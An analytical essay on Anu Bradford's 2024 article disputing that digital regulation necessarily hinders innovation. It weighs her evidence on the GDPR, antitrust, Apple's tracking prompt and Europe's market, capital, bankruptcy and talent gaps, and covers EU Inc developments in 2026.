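# Anu Bradford's "false choice" between digital regulation and innovation

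## The belief before 2024 that regulation holds back European technology

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that strict regulation of technology firms does not explain why Europe has produced so few large ones. She attributes Europe's lag to a divided market, thin capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and a failure to attract foreign talent, and concludes that a technology industry can thrive under firm regulation.

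Bradford is a professor at Columbia Law School. The *Northwestern University Law Review* published the article on October 6, 2024. A draft dated seven months earlier also circulates online. She had already written two related books. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes how EU rules come to govern business far outside Europe, and *Digital Empires* (2023) compares the American, Chinese and European ways of governing the digital economy.

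Bradford disputes the trade-off view, which holds that stricter digital regulation necessarily brings less innovation. She uses "digital regulation" to mean laws and enforcement that target technology firms or strongly affect how they operate, including privacy law, antitrust law, and rules for online platforms and AI. Most people who hold the view use "innovation" to mean technological progress that leads to economic growth. The most familiar reason for the view is compliance cost, since the money a firm spends on lawyers and redesigning products to meet a rule does not go to research.

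### American and European law

Bradford calls the American approach market-driven and the European approach rights-driven. The central American statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta, and Meta is also free to delete it. At the time of Bradford's article, Congress had passed no general privacy law, only narrow ones such as a 1998 statute on the data of children under thirteen, and had not updated its antitrust statutes for the digital economy. Bradford describes antitrust enforcement as weak.

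The EU passed a series of laws regulating digital technology. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets firms process personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts practices that the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", can use to shut out competitors. The Digital Services Act of the same year requires online services to act on illegal content and to account for how they moderate users' posts. The AI Act, which the EU was still finishing when Bradford wrote her draft, sets duties for AI systems according to how risky their use is and adds duties for general-purpose models. European regulators have also used ordinary antitrust law more readily, and have fined Google for favoring its own services.

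These laws had broad political support in Europe. The European Parliament passed the Digital Markets Act by 588 votes to 11, with 31 abstentions, while comparable bills stalled in the US Congress.

### The technology gap

The trade-off view gets much of its appeal from the fact that the EU has stricter digital laws than the United States and a weaker technology industry. Bradford gives figures for the industry gap in her March 2024 draft. Three EU-based companies (ASML, SAP and Accenture) were among the world's twenty largest technology companies on *Forbes*'s 2023 list, compared with eleven American ones. In 2020, European firms made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American firms 73%. Of the top 100 "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, fourteen were European in January 2024, and six of those were British.

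Europe has also lagged in AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

Most of these numbers measure the size of firms, which only roughly indicates how much they invent. Bradford still accepts the gap as beyond question and disputes only its cause. China seemed to strengthen the case against regulation. Bradford notes that until recently it regulated its internet firms about as lightly as the US did, and it also produced giants such as Alibaba and Tencent.

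### The case made by legal scholars

A comparison of this kind cannot show that the laws caused the gap. Two law professors tried to show that they did, both before the GDPR existed.

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), Anupam Chander argued that American internet companies beat European and Asian ones because American judges and legislators deliberately reduced the legal risks of internet business around the turn of the millennium. Europe, Japan and South Korea did not go nearly as far. The usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success are that it is near Stanford and Berkeley, that it has venture capital (investment in young, risky firms in exchange for a share of ownership), and that California law lets employees leave for a competitor, which spreads knowledge between firms. These advantages help to explain why Silicon Valley did better than other parts of the United States, but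 not why American internet companies beat foreign ones.

Chander imagines a venture capital firm in about 2005 deciding whether to put $100 million into a site where millions of people share text, photos and videos. If copyright owners could sue the site over its users' uploads, or a court could order it to check every post, the firm might lose its whole investment. American law removed most of that risk, so a start-up could raise the money it needed to survive until it had a working business.

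He located the difference in three bodies of law:

- **Liability for users' posts.** In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable, as a publisher, for a defamatory message on its bulletin board. Congress undid the ruling a year later with Section 230, and in 1997 a federal appeals court read the section to protect even a service that knew of a defamatory post and left it up. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 also protected hosts, but less completely. A host that knew of illegal material had to act, and member states could impose further duties of care.
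- **Copyright.** A 1998 American statute protects hosts and search engines that remove infringing material when the owner complains, and the doctrine of "fair use" lets judges excuse uses that no legislator foresaw. The EU's 2001 directive allowed only a fixed list of exceptions. An American appeals court accepted the small preview pictures in Google's image search as fair use, whereas a court in Hamburg refused to bring them under the right of quotation.
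- **Privacy.** American firms could launch a feature, watch how people reacted and adjust it. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, the forerunner of the GDPR, required a person's "unambiguous" consent before a firm processed personal data automatically.

Chander's main example for the privacy point is Facebook's News Feed, which in 2006 began sending each user's activity to all of that user's friends without asking permission. Users protested loudly, the company added some controls, the government did nothing, and the feature became the center of the product. Chander asks, without answering, whether a European social network could have done the same. He plainly thinks not, but he names no European company that tried something similar and had to stop.

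The two eBay lawsuits Chander compares are firmer evidence, because both had the same defendant and similar facts. In 2010 an American appeals court largely sided with eBay when the jeweler Tiffany sued over trademark infringement by sellers on the site. A year later, in a case brought by L'Oréal, the European Court of Justice held that eBay would lose its immunity if it had played an active enough role in the sellers' offers. European marketplaces faced a real legal risk that American ones largely escaped, but Chander did not try to count how many start-ups that risk prevented.

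Chander's article also describes a case in which American law was the more restrictive. Netflix linked its service to Facebook, so that friends could see what each other watched, in 44 of its 45 countries. It left out the United States because of a 1988 law on video rental records. The case supports Chander's mechanism, since one narrow privacy rule kept one product off a market. It gives less support to a claim about entire industries, because Netflix led its field without the feature.

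Chander qualified his argument, writing that law operates within a cultural and economic context and that what succeeds in one country may fail in another. He also disclosed that Google had helped fund the research.

In *The Privacy–Innovation Conundrum* (2015), Tal Zarsky of the University of Haifa considered only privacy law. He examined four arguments that privacy helps innovation: that it builds trust, frees people to be creative, lowers barriers for new competitors, and creates demand for privacy-protecting products. He found all of them weaker than the opposite argument, that privacy law hinders innovation.

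He put more weight on the supply of personal data than on compliance costs. Personal data is the raw material of the information economy, he argued, and strict privacy law makes it scarce. A firm can often satisfy a consent rule, he pointed out, by adding a few buttons and menus, but it can then use only the data that people have agreed to share. A purpose-limitation rule confines the firm to the uses it named when it collected the data, so it needs new permission for any use it thinks of later. Facebook, in his example, takes what people enter to set up a profile and reuses it to recommend friends and tailor advertisements. Much of what made the company successful is hard to reconcile with such a rule.

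Zarsky then turned to the US and the EU and wrote of "an inescapable linkage" between the strength of privacy law and the level of innovation. Bradford quotes the phrase in her draft and presents him as a fairly confident believer in the trade-off, but he was more hesitant. He wrote that with only two places to compare, the value of such findings is "extremely limited and speculative", and he listed other possible causes, including scarce venture capital, European attitudes to risk and the role of American universities.

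Zarsky did not treat those causes as a full explanation, because two examples suggested to him that Europeans could take risks, find money and get to market early. These were Minitel, the French network of the 1980s, and StudiVZ, a German social network that once turned down an offer from Facebook. Neither example is strong evidence. The French telephone company ran Minitel and charged for it on the phone bill, so it shows little about private risk-taking. StudiVZ lost its users to what Zarsky himself describes as a better product, and he offers no evidence that privacy law made StudiVZ worse.

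He suggested that if further studies showed that privacy law held innovation back, the EU might slightly relax its rules where the public does not much mind how firms use its data. He also considered the opposite, strict privacy rules worldwide, which could spread through the process that Bradford had named the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article. He rejected this as too risky, because under strict European rules there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon.

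### Firms, legislators and the defenders of regulation

Politicians and companies made the argument without most of these qualifications. At a congressional hearing on privacy in 2012, Marsha Blackburn, then a member of the House, warned that revenues fall and innovation stalls under the European model. Apple told the European Commission in 2020 that forcing its products to work with those of other companies would stifle innovation. When a House committee took up a set of antitrust bills in 2021, members of both parties objected that the bills would slow American innovation or help China.

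The companies had an interest in the outcome. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta spent more than $55 million on lobbying the federal government that year, up from $34 million in 2020. Their interest does not make the claim false, but nearly all the statements Bradford collects from companies and legislators are predictions or assertions. The view has persisted since her article came out. *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in early 2025 that the EU was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules.

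Bradford writes that many supporters of the EU's laws also assumed that protecting digital rights reduces innovation somewhat, but thought the protection was worth it. Chander described the same tradeoff from the American side, where weak privacy law and broad immunity for platforms were "a price to be paid" for two decades of invention. The two camps therefore disagreed about values, in particular how much innovation a society should give up for how much protection. Bradford rejected the assumption they shared. If she is right, the EU can keep its rules and must look elsewhere for the cause of its lag, and Congress can regulate without expecting to lose America's lead.

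Bradford probably overstates how widely defenders of regulation accepted a trade-off with innovation. Her draft supports that claim only with a page of Chander, who was explaining American success and not speaking for Europe's regulators. Some defenders had already rejected the trade-off. Zarsky mentions a statement in which a hundred privacy scholars backed the proposal that became the GDPR, and the first criticism they answered was that privacy and innovation conflict. In 2020 Yafit Lev-Aretz and Katherine Strandburg argued in *Privacy Regulation and Innovation Policy* that well-designed regulation is more likely to redirect innovation toward socially useful ends than to reduce it overall. They were writing about markets in personal information, while Bradford extended the objection to antitrust and AI rules and combined it with a rival explanation of why the large firms are American.

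## The 2024 article's case against an inevitable trade-off

Bradford makes three claims of different strength in the published article, which also appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025). The most modest is that regulation need not reduce innovation. She writes that strict rules do not "inherently" prevent powerful technology companies from emerging. The trade-off view holds that regulation unavoidably reduces innovation, so one good counterexample would refute it, such as a firm or industry that innovated at least as much under a strict rule as it would have without one.

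Bradford also claims that regulation is not the main cause of the technology gap. No single example can settle that, because it requires estimating how much of the gap would remain if Europe had had American rules, and making similar estimates for the other possible causes. She does not estimate regulation's share, and she admits that the contribution of her own four causes is not "easy to measure".

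Near the end, Bradford goes further and calls the causal link between strict regulation and a weak technology industry "a perception, not a reality". To support this she would need evidence that the effect of regulation is close to zero, which is hard to show even with good data. She retreats from the claim in the next paragraph, where she writes that her alternative explanations do not mean digital regulation could never slow technological progress. In her conclusion she says that regulation "is not immaterial".

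Bradford's advice to governments depends on which claim is right. She tells the EU that it need not repeal the GDPR, and tells American legislators that moving toward European rules would not generally set the country back. The modest claim is not enough to support that advice, because a rule that leaves room for innovation may still reduce it. If regulation accounted for a fifth of the gap, Bradford would be right that it was not the main cause, but legislators would still face a trade-off.

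### How a rule can redirect innovation

The argument from compliance cost assumes that a firm's products are fixed. Bradford answers with the Porter hypothesis, which the business scholar Michael Porter proposed in 1991 and developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argue that when a rule forces a firm to redesign a product or production process, the firm may find a cheaper process or a better product that it had not looked for. If it does so before its competitors, it may also capture the market for products that meet the rule. Porter and van der Linde call these gains "innovation offsets", and when they exceed the cost of compliance, the firm is better off than before. New firms can also benefit by entering the market with products designed for the rule from the start.

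The hypothesis describes what can happen, and the result in each case depends on whether the gains outweigh the costs. A firm that could profit from a redesign should not need a law to make it try, so the hypothesis is most plausible where managers have overlooked an opportunity, or where a redesign is profitable only once competitors have to make it too.

As Bradford notes, most research on regulation and innovation concerns other fields, especially environmental law. Those findings may not carry over to data. A factory that cuts its emissions may save fuel or materials it was wasting. But firms make money from personal data, a point central to Zarsky's case against strict privacy law. A firm that has to collect less of it gives up an input, and it is less obvious what would offset the loss.

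Bradford also uses the legal scholar Richard Stewart's 1981 distinction between market and social innovation. Market innovation means new products or processes whose economic gains the firm can capture. Social innovation means benefits to society that the firm cannot sell, such as cleaner air. A rule can reduce market innovation while increasing social innovation, and a single invention can provide both. Bradford counts the privacy and personal autonomy that people gain from the GDPR among these social benefits.

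This widens the meaning of "innovation". People who hold the trade-off view mostly mean market innovation, so they can agree that the GDPR protects privacy and still hold that view. If a company simply stops collecting some data, its users may be better off, but nobody has invented anything. Stewart's distinction is a good reason to consider more than market innovation when judging a law, but to refute the trade-off view on its own terms, Bradford needs cases where market innovation held steady or increased.

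Bradford offers several examples from outside privacy law. Patents and copyright are government rules meant to encourage invention. The 1984 breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T and rules requiring carriers to treat all content providers equally are both widely thought to have helped the internet develop. Bradford also cites a 2012 paper by the economist Knut Blind, who found that strict rules tend to prompt more radical innovations than lenient ones, and that initially negative effects can become positive in the long run. This evidence supports the claim that regulation need not reduce innovation. It is weak evidence about the GDPR, however, because a law that opens a monopolist's network to newcomers works quite differently from one that limits what every firm may do with data.

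### Apple's tracking prompt

Bradford's main example of profitable privacy protection is Apple. In April 2021 the company released an iPhone update that asks users whether apps such as Facebook may track them. Most refused. In one early analysis that Bradford cites, 96% of American users opted out. In February 2022 Meta disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, and its share price fell by 26%. Apple's advertising revenue soared because the company could still use data generated on its own devices. Bradford concludes that Apple produced a social innovation, better privacy, and made money from it.

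The example is weak evidence for the Porter hypothesis, which is about firms that innovate because a rule makes them. No law required the prompt, and Bradford describes Apple's privacy practices as partly a response to EU regulation and partly a deliberate business strategy, without trying to separate the two.

Apple also gained partly by putting its rivals at a disadvantage. It used its control of the iPhone's operating system to make data harder for other companies to get while keeping its own supply. Bradford acknowledges that the change "tilted the marketplace in Apple's favor", but she counts this among the rewards of innovation. Some of Apple's new advertising revenue may be money that advertisers would otherwise have spent with Meta, and such a transfer can make one firm richer without increasing innovation overall. Bradford gives no evidence on whether the prompt led to new products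 or better ways of advertising, by Apple or by anyone else.

The episode shows that many people choose privacy when a company offers it to them in a single tap. But users give up nothing by declining to be tracked, so their choice does not show that customers will pay more for a private product or switch to one.

Bradford then applies the Porter hypothesis to Meta. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators, decided that Meta needed users' specific consent before using data from its own platform to personalize advertisements. She suggests that Meta or new competitors might respond by inventing a more private and eventually profitable form of advertising.

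Microsoft's position gives Bradford some further support. The company told the US government in 2014 that strong data protection and innovative uses of data were compatible, and it backed the GDPR early. But Bradford points out that this position is easy to hold for a company that does not depend on targeted advertising, and she wonders whether it will last now that Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, whose models need large amounts of data.

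### Competition and innovation

The antitrust part of the article centers on an old dispute in economics. Joseph Schumpeter argued that the prospect of monopoly profits drives firms to innovate. Kenneth Arrow answered that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a competitor does, because part of what it earns from the product only replaces profits it already had. According to Bradford, the prevailing view is that competitive markets on balance produce more innovation than monopolies, although the most intense competition is not ideal either. There is little direct evidence about antitrust enforcement, and it is mixed. She cites Dora Marinova and colleagues (2005), who linked civil suits by the US Department of Justice to innovative activity, and Andrew Young and William Shughart (2010), who found that antitrust enforcement hampers productivity growth at least temporarily. The evidence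 is sufficient for her limited conclusion that antitrust law does not "categorically suppress" innovation.

### Studies of the GDPR

Economists have studied the GDPR more than any other digital regulation, and most of the studies Bradford cites count against her argument, though she reports them fairly. She writes that by May 2018, America's Fortune 500 companies had spent about $7.8 billion on complying with the law, or $16 million each. The figure comes from testimony by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives. It is less exact than it looks, because a McKinsey report that she quotes in a later footnote gives the same total for the Fortune *Global* 500. These companies are all large, and the research she cites suggests that the law burdened small firms more.

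Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied Google's app store and found that many apps left it after the GDPR took effect. They concluded that the law had slowed innovation, whatever its privacy benefits. Bradford replies in a footnote that more apps do not always mean more innovation, because some are only copies of others. This is a fair objection to counting apps, but it defends her position only if the apps that disappeared were mostly copies, and she has no evidence that they were. No one can inspect the apps that the law kept developers from launching, and Bradford herself says that high compliance costs may keep small firms from entering a market.

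James Bessen and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI start-ups, which often depend on third-party data because they have few customers of their own to collect data from. The GDPR made that data more expensive to obtain and use. Bradford cites *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, for the point that start-ups may find it harder to raise funds if investors expect the law to add to their costs. The paper measured short-run effects, so it does not rule out the later recovery that Blind's work allows for, but it gives no reason to expect one.

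Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) examined a different outcome in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. Bradford cites their work to support her statement that the GDPR may have protected or even strengthened the largest technology companies, which are better able to comply. Concentration does not by itself show a loss of innovation, but Bradford sides with Arrow in her discussion of antitrust, arguing that strong competition encourages firms to innovate. If she is right, a privacy law that weakens competition gives firms less reason to innovate, as well as requiring them to spend money on compliance. She accepts this, noting that incumbents may have less reason to innovate when small rivals leave the market.

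Bradford weighs these studies against signs that the GDPR has changed what companies work on. Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft offer GDPR protections to users worldwide, and the European Commission argues that people who trust a firm with their data will prefer its products. But extending a privacy policy to more countries is closer to compliance than to invention. The Commission's argument also depends on customers knowing about privacy and acting on it. Bradford cites a survey in which 73% of Europeans had heard of at least one of their rights under the law but only three in ten knew of all of them. She concludes cautiously that privacy regulation has prompted new products, many of which serve society and, "arguably", the market.

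Zarsky reviewed Bradford's article in March 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, and described the findings on the GDPR so far as inconclusive. Some studies found less innovation in cutting-edge projects and more in areas oriented toward compliance, while others found effects that partly cancel out. The first pattern roughly fits Bradford's account of redirected innovation, but it also fits the trade-off view. Whether it is a loss depends on how much the abandoned projects were worth.

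Zarsky called the GDPR a natural experiment without a control group. Researchers can compare innovation before and after a known date, but American companies are a poor comparison because many of them serve Europeans and changed their products too. If the law slowed innovation in both Europe and the United States, comparing the two would make the damage look smaller than it was.

Critics say that privacy regulators brought few cases under the GDPR and often imposed modest fines, although the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023. Bradford concedes that at worst the law imposed costs without delivering the privacy it promised. Weak enforcement also means that a study finding little harm to innovation would be only limited evidence about the effects of strict regulation.

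### Google and Facebook came first

Bradford also makes two arguments from history, one of them about timing. She writes that Europe did not regulate its digital economy heavily before 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. If strict regulation were the reason Europe lacks such companies, Europe should have produced some before 2010, but it did not.

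This is a good answer to anyone who blames the GDPR or the AI Act for the absence of a European Google, since neither law existed when the gap opened. It does not answer Chander and Zarsky, who blamed laws that were already in force. Bradford says the 1995 Data Protection Directive protected people less than the GDPR does, but the relevant comparison is with American law at the time, which was laxer still. She also says the 2000 Electronic Commerce Directive closely resembled Section 230, but she does not address Chander's examples of how the two differed.

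Bradford names the 1995 directive as the only other notable EU technology regulation in force before 2010, but this omits the 2001 copyright directive, which Chander had also blamed. Her definition of digital regulation also includes antitrust enforcement, and on the next page she lists European decisions against Microsoft in 2004 and Intel in 2009. The years before 2010 were therefore not as free of regulation as her argument requires, although the antitrust cases were against large American firms and probably deterred few European founders.

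The argument doesn't cover what happened afterward. Later rules could still have prolonged or widened a gap that opened for other reasons.

Bradford adds that European rules are milder than their critics suggest, because member states have to compromise over each law and the laws are meant to help trade within Europe as well as protect rights. If so, regulation is less likely to be the main cause of the gap. But this also weakens her larger claim that an industry can thrive under strict rules, because evidence from mild rules cannot show that strict ones are harmless.

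### Rules aimed at American giants

Bradford also argues from history that EU regulation has fallen mainly on large American companies, which have kept innovating. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, €4.34 billion in 2018 and €1.49 billion in 2019, and reached a settlement with Amazon in 2022. European rules on privacy, content, copyright and digital taxes have also mostly affected American firms. She finds it hard to see how any of this held them back. She acknowledges that they might have innovated even more without the rules, but says few people seem worried about that.

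Google's survival is very little evidence of how small firms fare under regulation, because large firms bear fixed costs more easily. In an invented example, two companies each have to spend €200,000 a year to comply with a privacy rule. One has revenue of €2 million, so compliance takes 10% of it. The other has revenue of €2 billion, so compliance takes 0.01%. The larger company could carry on as before while the smaller one gave up a product or closed. Real costs are not entirely fixed, since a bigger company has more data and products to check, but its costs would have to be a thousand times higher to make the burden equal. Bradford makes the same point about the GDPR, saying that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms and that many European firms are small.

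American companies also had time to grow at home before these rules applied to them, and they can still try out a product in the United States before adapting it for Europe. The rules apply to a European start-up from its first day.

The reply works less well against the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to the largest platforms. A small European competitor does not pay to comply with it and may benefit if it opens a gatekeeper's market, so critics need another mechanism. The consultancy Oxera, in a 2020 study that Amazon commissioned, argued that new firms have less reason to pursue success because they know it will bring them under the act. The source is hardly neutral, and a start-up would already be very successful by the time it had to worry about becoming a gatekeeper. Still, Bradford cites evidence for this kind of mechanism. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen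 (2021) found that companies hesitate to invest when hiring more people would bring them under more regulation.

Zarsky, one of the scholars Bradford set out to rebut, reviewed the article for Jotwell. He called her points about timing, the dual purpose of EU law and its American targets "particularly insightful", but wrote that each "can be countered", without saying how. He recommended the article warmly but did not say that it had changed his mind, and he expected Europe's limits on data use to significantly affect AI development there.

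### A comparison without China

Almost all of Bradford's evidence about the technology gap comes from the United States and the EU, which differ in their digital regulation, in the four respects she considers more important, and in other ways. Zarsky's 2015 warning about comparing only two places applies equally to Bradford's alternative explanation. She needs evidence from elsewhere that capital, bankruptcy law and the other factors have the effects she attributes to them.

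China would be a helpful and obvious third case, but Bradford stated in her March 2024 draft that she was leaving Chinese regulation out of her analysis. China's record seems to fit the trade-off view, but it also fits part of her explanation, because Chinese companies, like American ones, can grow in a large and fairly uniform home market. Including China would therefore not decide between the two accounts, but Bradford would have had to say which features China does and does not share with the United States.

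Researchers could also test the trade-off in China by comparing Chinese companies before and after the country tightened its rules, since its home market stayed large throughout. Zarsky advised readers to keep Chinese competition constantly in mind and mentioned the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek succeeded after China had begun to regulate its internet platforms more strictly, which counts somewhat against the trade-off view. But DeepSeek develops AI models and isn't the kind of platform those rules targeted, and one company's success cannot show how the rest of the industry would have done under the old rules.

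## Markets, capital, bankruptcy law and talent as the causes of Europe's lag

In her March 2024 draft, Bradford argues that her four alternative causes of the technology gap affect innovation in a simpler way than privacy or antitrust law does, since it is hard to see how a fragmented market or a shortage of money could help a start-up.

### A divided market

Software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, so a firm gains a great deal from reaching many customers quickly. An American start-up can sell to more than 300 million people who mostly share a language, while a European one starts in a much smaller country and faces new languages, tastes and laws at each border. Bradford gives the example of Amazon, which could begin by selling English-language books across the United States, whereas a European bookseller would have needed different stock for different countries.

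The EU can do little about its 24 official languages, but governments created the legal barriers to trade between member states. A firm has to register for value-added tax (VAT) in every member state where it stores goods. In a 2019 survey by Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce, more than 60% of businesses called VAT procedures a significant or very significant obstacle.

Common EU laws do not always remove these differences. Under the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, a video service should only have to follow the law of its home state, but several governments have added their own levies, reporting duties and investment requirements. The European Parliament debated a revision of the directive in late November 2026, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) by EPRS, the Parliament's research service.

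Bradford reports that only 4% of the digital services consumed in the EU in 2015 were sold across borders. She also cites a 2020 McKinsey study in which about 70% of European unicorns had needed a global or partly global presence, compared with 50% of American ones. EPRS (2026) quotes a more recent International Monetary Fund estimate that the remaining barriers within the single market are equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Economists usually infer such figures from how little countries trade with each other, so the estimates can include the effects of differences in language and taste as well as law.

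American companies face the same languages and tax rules as European ones when they sell in Europe, yet Google and Facebook succeeded there. They arrived with money and a tested product from their home market, which fits Bradford's account. But Spotify grew from Sweden, a country of about ten million people, so a company can become large despite a small home market.

The EU's main response has been EU Inc., a company form that founders could choose instead of a national one. The European Commission proposed it on March 18, 2026. It is also known as the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside 27 national systems. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Brussels targets faster company creation aiming to boost competitiveness* (2026), founders could register online within 48 hours for less than €100, with no minimum capital, and submit their information once through an EU interface that links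 the national registers.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on October 23. It kept the fast registration but left out a central register, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). A founders' campaign warned that without the register the system could remain divided along national lines. On October 26, the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in Parliament, and Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) described obstacles that made adoption that year difficult. Even in its original form, EU Inc. would not give Europe a single VAT system or consumer law.

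### One EU law or 27 national ones

Bradford defends the EU's digital laws by pointing to Europe's divided market. Without the GDPR or the AI Act, she argues, Europe would have "twenty-seven different digital regulations" rather than none. A single EU law removes some of that complexity, so she thinks laws such as the GDPR are more likely to help innovation than harm it. The Commission made the same argument for the AI Act in its 2021 impact assessment, which cited a German proposal for a national system with five levels of risk.

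Whether a firm benefits from a single EU rulebook depends on how many countries it sells in. In an invented example, complying with one strict EU rulebook costs a firm €300,000 however many states it sells in, while complying with each lighter national rulebook costs €50,000. The EU rulebook then costs less only for firms that sell in more than six states.

| States where the firm sells | Cost under national laws | Cost under the EU law | Effect of the EU law |
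|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50,000 | €300,000 | €250,000 more |
| 4 | €200,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 more |
| 6 | €300,000 | €300,000 | None |
| 27 | €1,350,000 | €300,000 | €1,050,000 less |

The EU law helps a firm that already sells across the EU but burdens a new one. A start-up that hopes to expand might still prefer the EU law, but it would have to pay the full €300,000 before it had much revenue. Under national laws, it could pay as it entered each market, and it would have spent only €50,000 if it failed in its first country.

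The example also assumes that national authorities apply the EU law identically, which Bradford's own evidence contradicts. If local differences added €10,000 per state to the cost of the EU law, a firm would need to sell in eight states to save money. But national laws may also conflict, making a product legal in one state and illegal in another. The firm would then have to build separate versions, and complying with 27 laws could cost much more than 27 times as much as complying with one.

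Bradford's comparison also omits a third option, a common EU law with lighter duties. If such a law cost the firm €100,000, it would cost the same as complying with national rules in two states and less than complying with them in three or more. It would also be cheaper than the strict EU law for every firm. Her argument is therefore a good reason for the EU to legislate in place of its member states, but it does not show how strict the EU law should be. The argument is more convincing for privacy, where European countries already had their own laws, than for new technologies that some governments might have left unregulated.

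### Late-stage capital

European start-ups have historically depended more on banks than American ones have, and banks are usually too cautious to fund a company that will probably fail but might become enormous. Venture capital funds accept those odds because a few large successes can pay for many losses. Laura Bottazzi and colleagues, whom Bradford cites, found that institutional investors supplied 56% to 76% of American venture capital from 1991 to 2000, compared with 13% to 34% in Europe.

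Much of the money in American venture capital came from pension funds and universities. In the late 1970s the US government relaxed rules that had kept pension funds in "safe" investments, and by some estimates the money entrusted to venture capital funds grew tenfold in the early 1980s. In a 2017 survey of leading venture capital firms worldwide, public pension funds had supplied 27% of the committed capital. University endowments, which can also wait many years for a return, provided about half the money in each partnership that the firm Greylock Partners raised from the 1970s onward. European universities have much smaller endowments, and European law largely restricts pension funds from investing in private companies.

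The funding shortage is worst when a company is trying to expand. European founders can often raise their first money at home, but McKinsey found in 2020 that European venture funding, as a proportion of American funding, fell by about half in the late "D" and "E" rounds. Bradford adds that the US government paid for much early research, including the forerunner of the internet, through its defense research agency, DARPA. The EU has no equivalent on that scale.

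Promising European firms can seek capital in California, but Bradford argues that venture capitalists prefer companies near them, whose founders they know and can supervise. However, she also reports that American firms' investments in European ventures tripled between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion, which suggests that distance has become less of a barrier.

A harder problem for her account is that scarce capital may be partly a result of the technology gap. Investors put money where they expect high returns, so a region with few successful technology companies attracts less of it. Anything that lowers expected returns in Europe, including regulation, could then reduce investment. The American pension reform is better evidence for her account than the transatlantic comparison, because venture capital increased greatly after the law changed.

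The EU has been trying to join its national capital markets since it launched the Capital Markets Union in 2015, but Bradford describes progress as slow. In March 2025 the Commission presented a broader plan, the Savings and Investments Union, partly to move household savings from bank deposits into investments. Ireland gave the related laws priority during its Council presidency in the second half of 2026, according to PwC Legal's *EU Inc and the 28th Regime* (2026), and Parliament voted on investor-protection rules in November. Those rules concern ordinary savers, so any effect on late-stage funding for start-ups would be indirect.

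### Bankruptcy and the fear of failure

Founders usually need money before venture capitalists will consider them. They spend their savings, borrow on their own credit or ask their families, and if the business fails they may go bankrupt themselves. A bankruptcy law that keeps them in debt for years discourages them from starting a business and stops those who fail from trying again.

The legal scholar John Armour compared the United States with ten European jurisdictions and found that personal insolvency law was generally harsher in Europe, and that harsh law discouraged people from starting risky businesses and so reduced the demand for venture capital. In a 2018 report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Müge Adalet McGowan and Dan Andrews compared how long bankrupt entrepreneurs had to wait to be released from their debts and which assets they could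 keep. They found that the rules were most lenient in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and among the harshest in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Portugal.

That ranking is a poor match for the success of each country's technology industry. Sweden produced Spotify under one of the harsher bankruptcy regimes, while Turkey has no industry comparable to America's. Other differences between countries could explain the mismatch, but they also make it hard to credit American success to bankruptcy law.

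Studies of reforms within one country avoid part of this problem, because its culture and economy stay roughly the same. Ali Sadeghi and Ewald Kibler (2022) studied a bankruptcy reform in Finland using the synthetic control method, which compares a country after a reform with a weighted mix of other countries that resembled it beforehand. They found no relationship between the reform and entrepreneurship. Bradford mentions this only in a footnote. She also cites Geraldo Cerqueiro and María Fabiana Penas (2017) as evidence that lenient law can hurt start-ups. Lenders who expect to recover less from a bankrupt founder may lend less or charge more.

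Bradford thinks culture matters too. In a survey published in 2002, half of Europeans named insolvency as the greatest risk of starting a business, compared with 30% of Americans. In the 2020 McKinsey study, 17% of German press coverage of entrepreneurship was positive, compared with 39% in the US. People may fear bankruptcy more where the law treats it more harshly, so the law could be partly causing these attitudes. If they have other causes, changing the law will achieve less than Bradford hopes.

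A 2019 EU directive made it easier for entrepreneurs to get a second chance and for struggling companies to restructure their debts, somewhat as Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code does. The Commission proposed further harmonization in 2022 and included faster insolvency procedures in its EU Inc proposal. The Council removed the chapter on those procedures from its version in October 2026. In *EU Inc*, a blog post on the negotiations, Hoeijmakers (2026) suggests that some of the Council's changes preserved national arrangements, while others dealt with legal protections or practical concerns.

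### Foreign talent

The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, found in 2018 that 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups had an immigrant founder. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2022) found that immigrants were 80% more likely than people born in the US to found a firm. Bradford also cites a survey of leading AI researchers in which 60% worked at American institutions and 11% at European ones. Of those working in the United States, 18% had earned their first degree in Europe.

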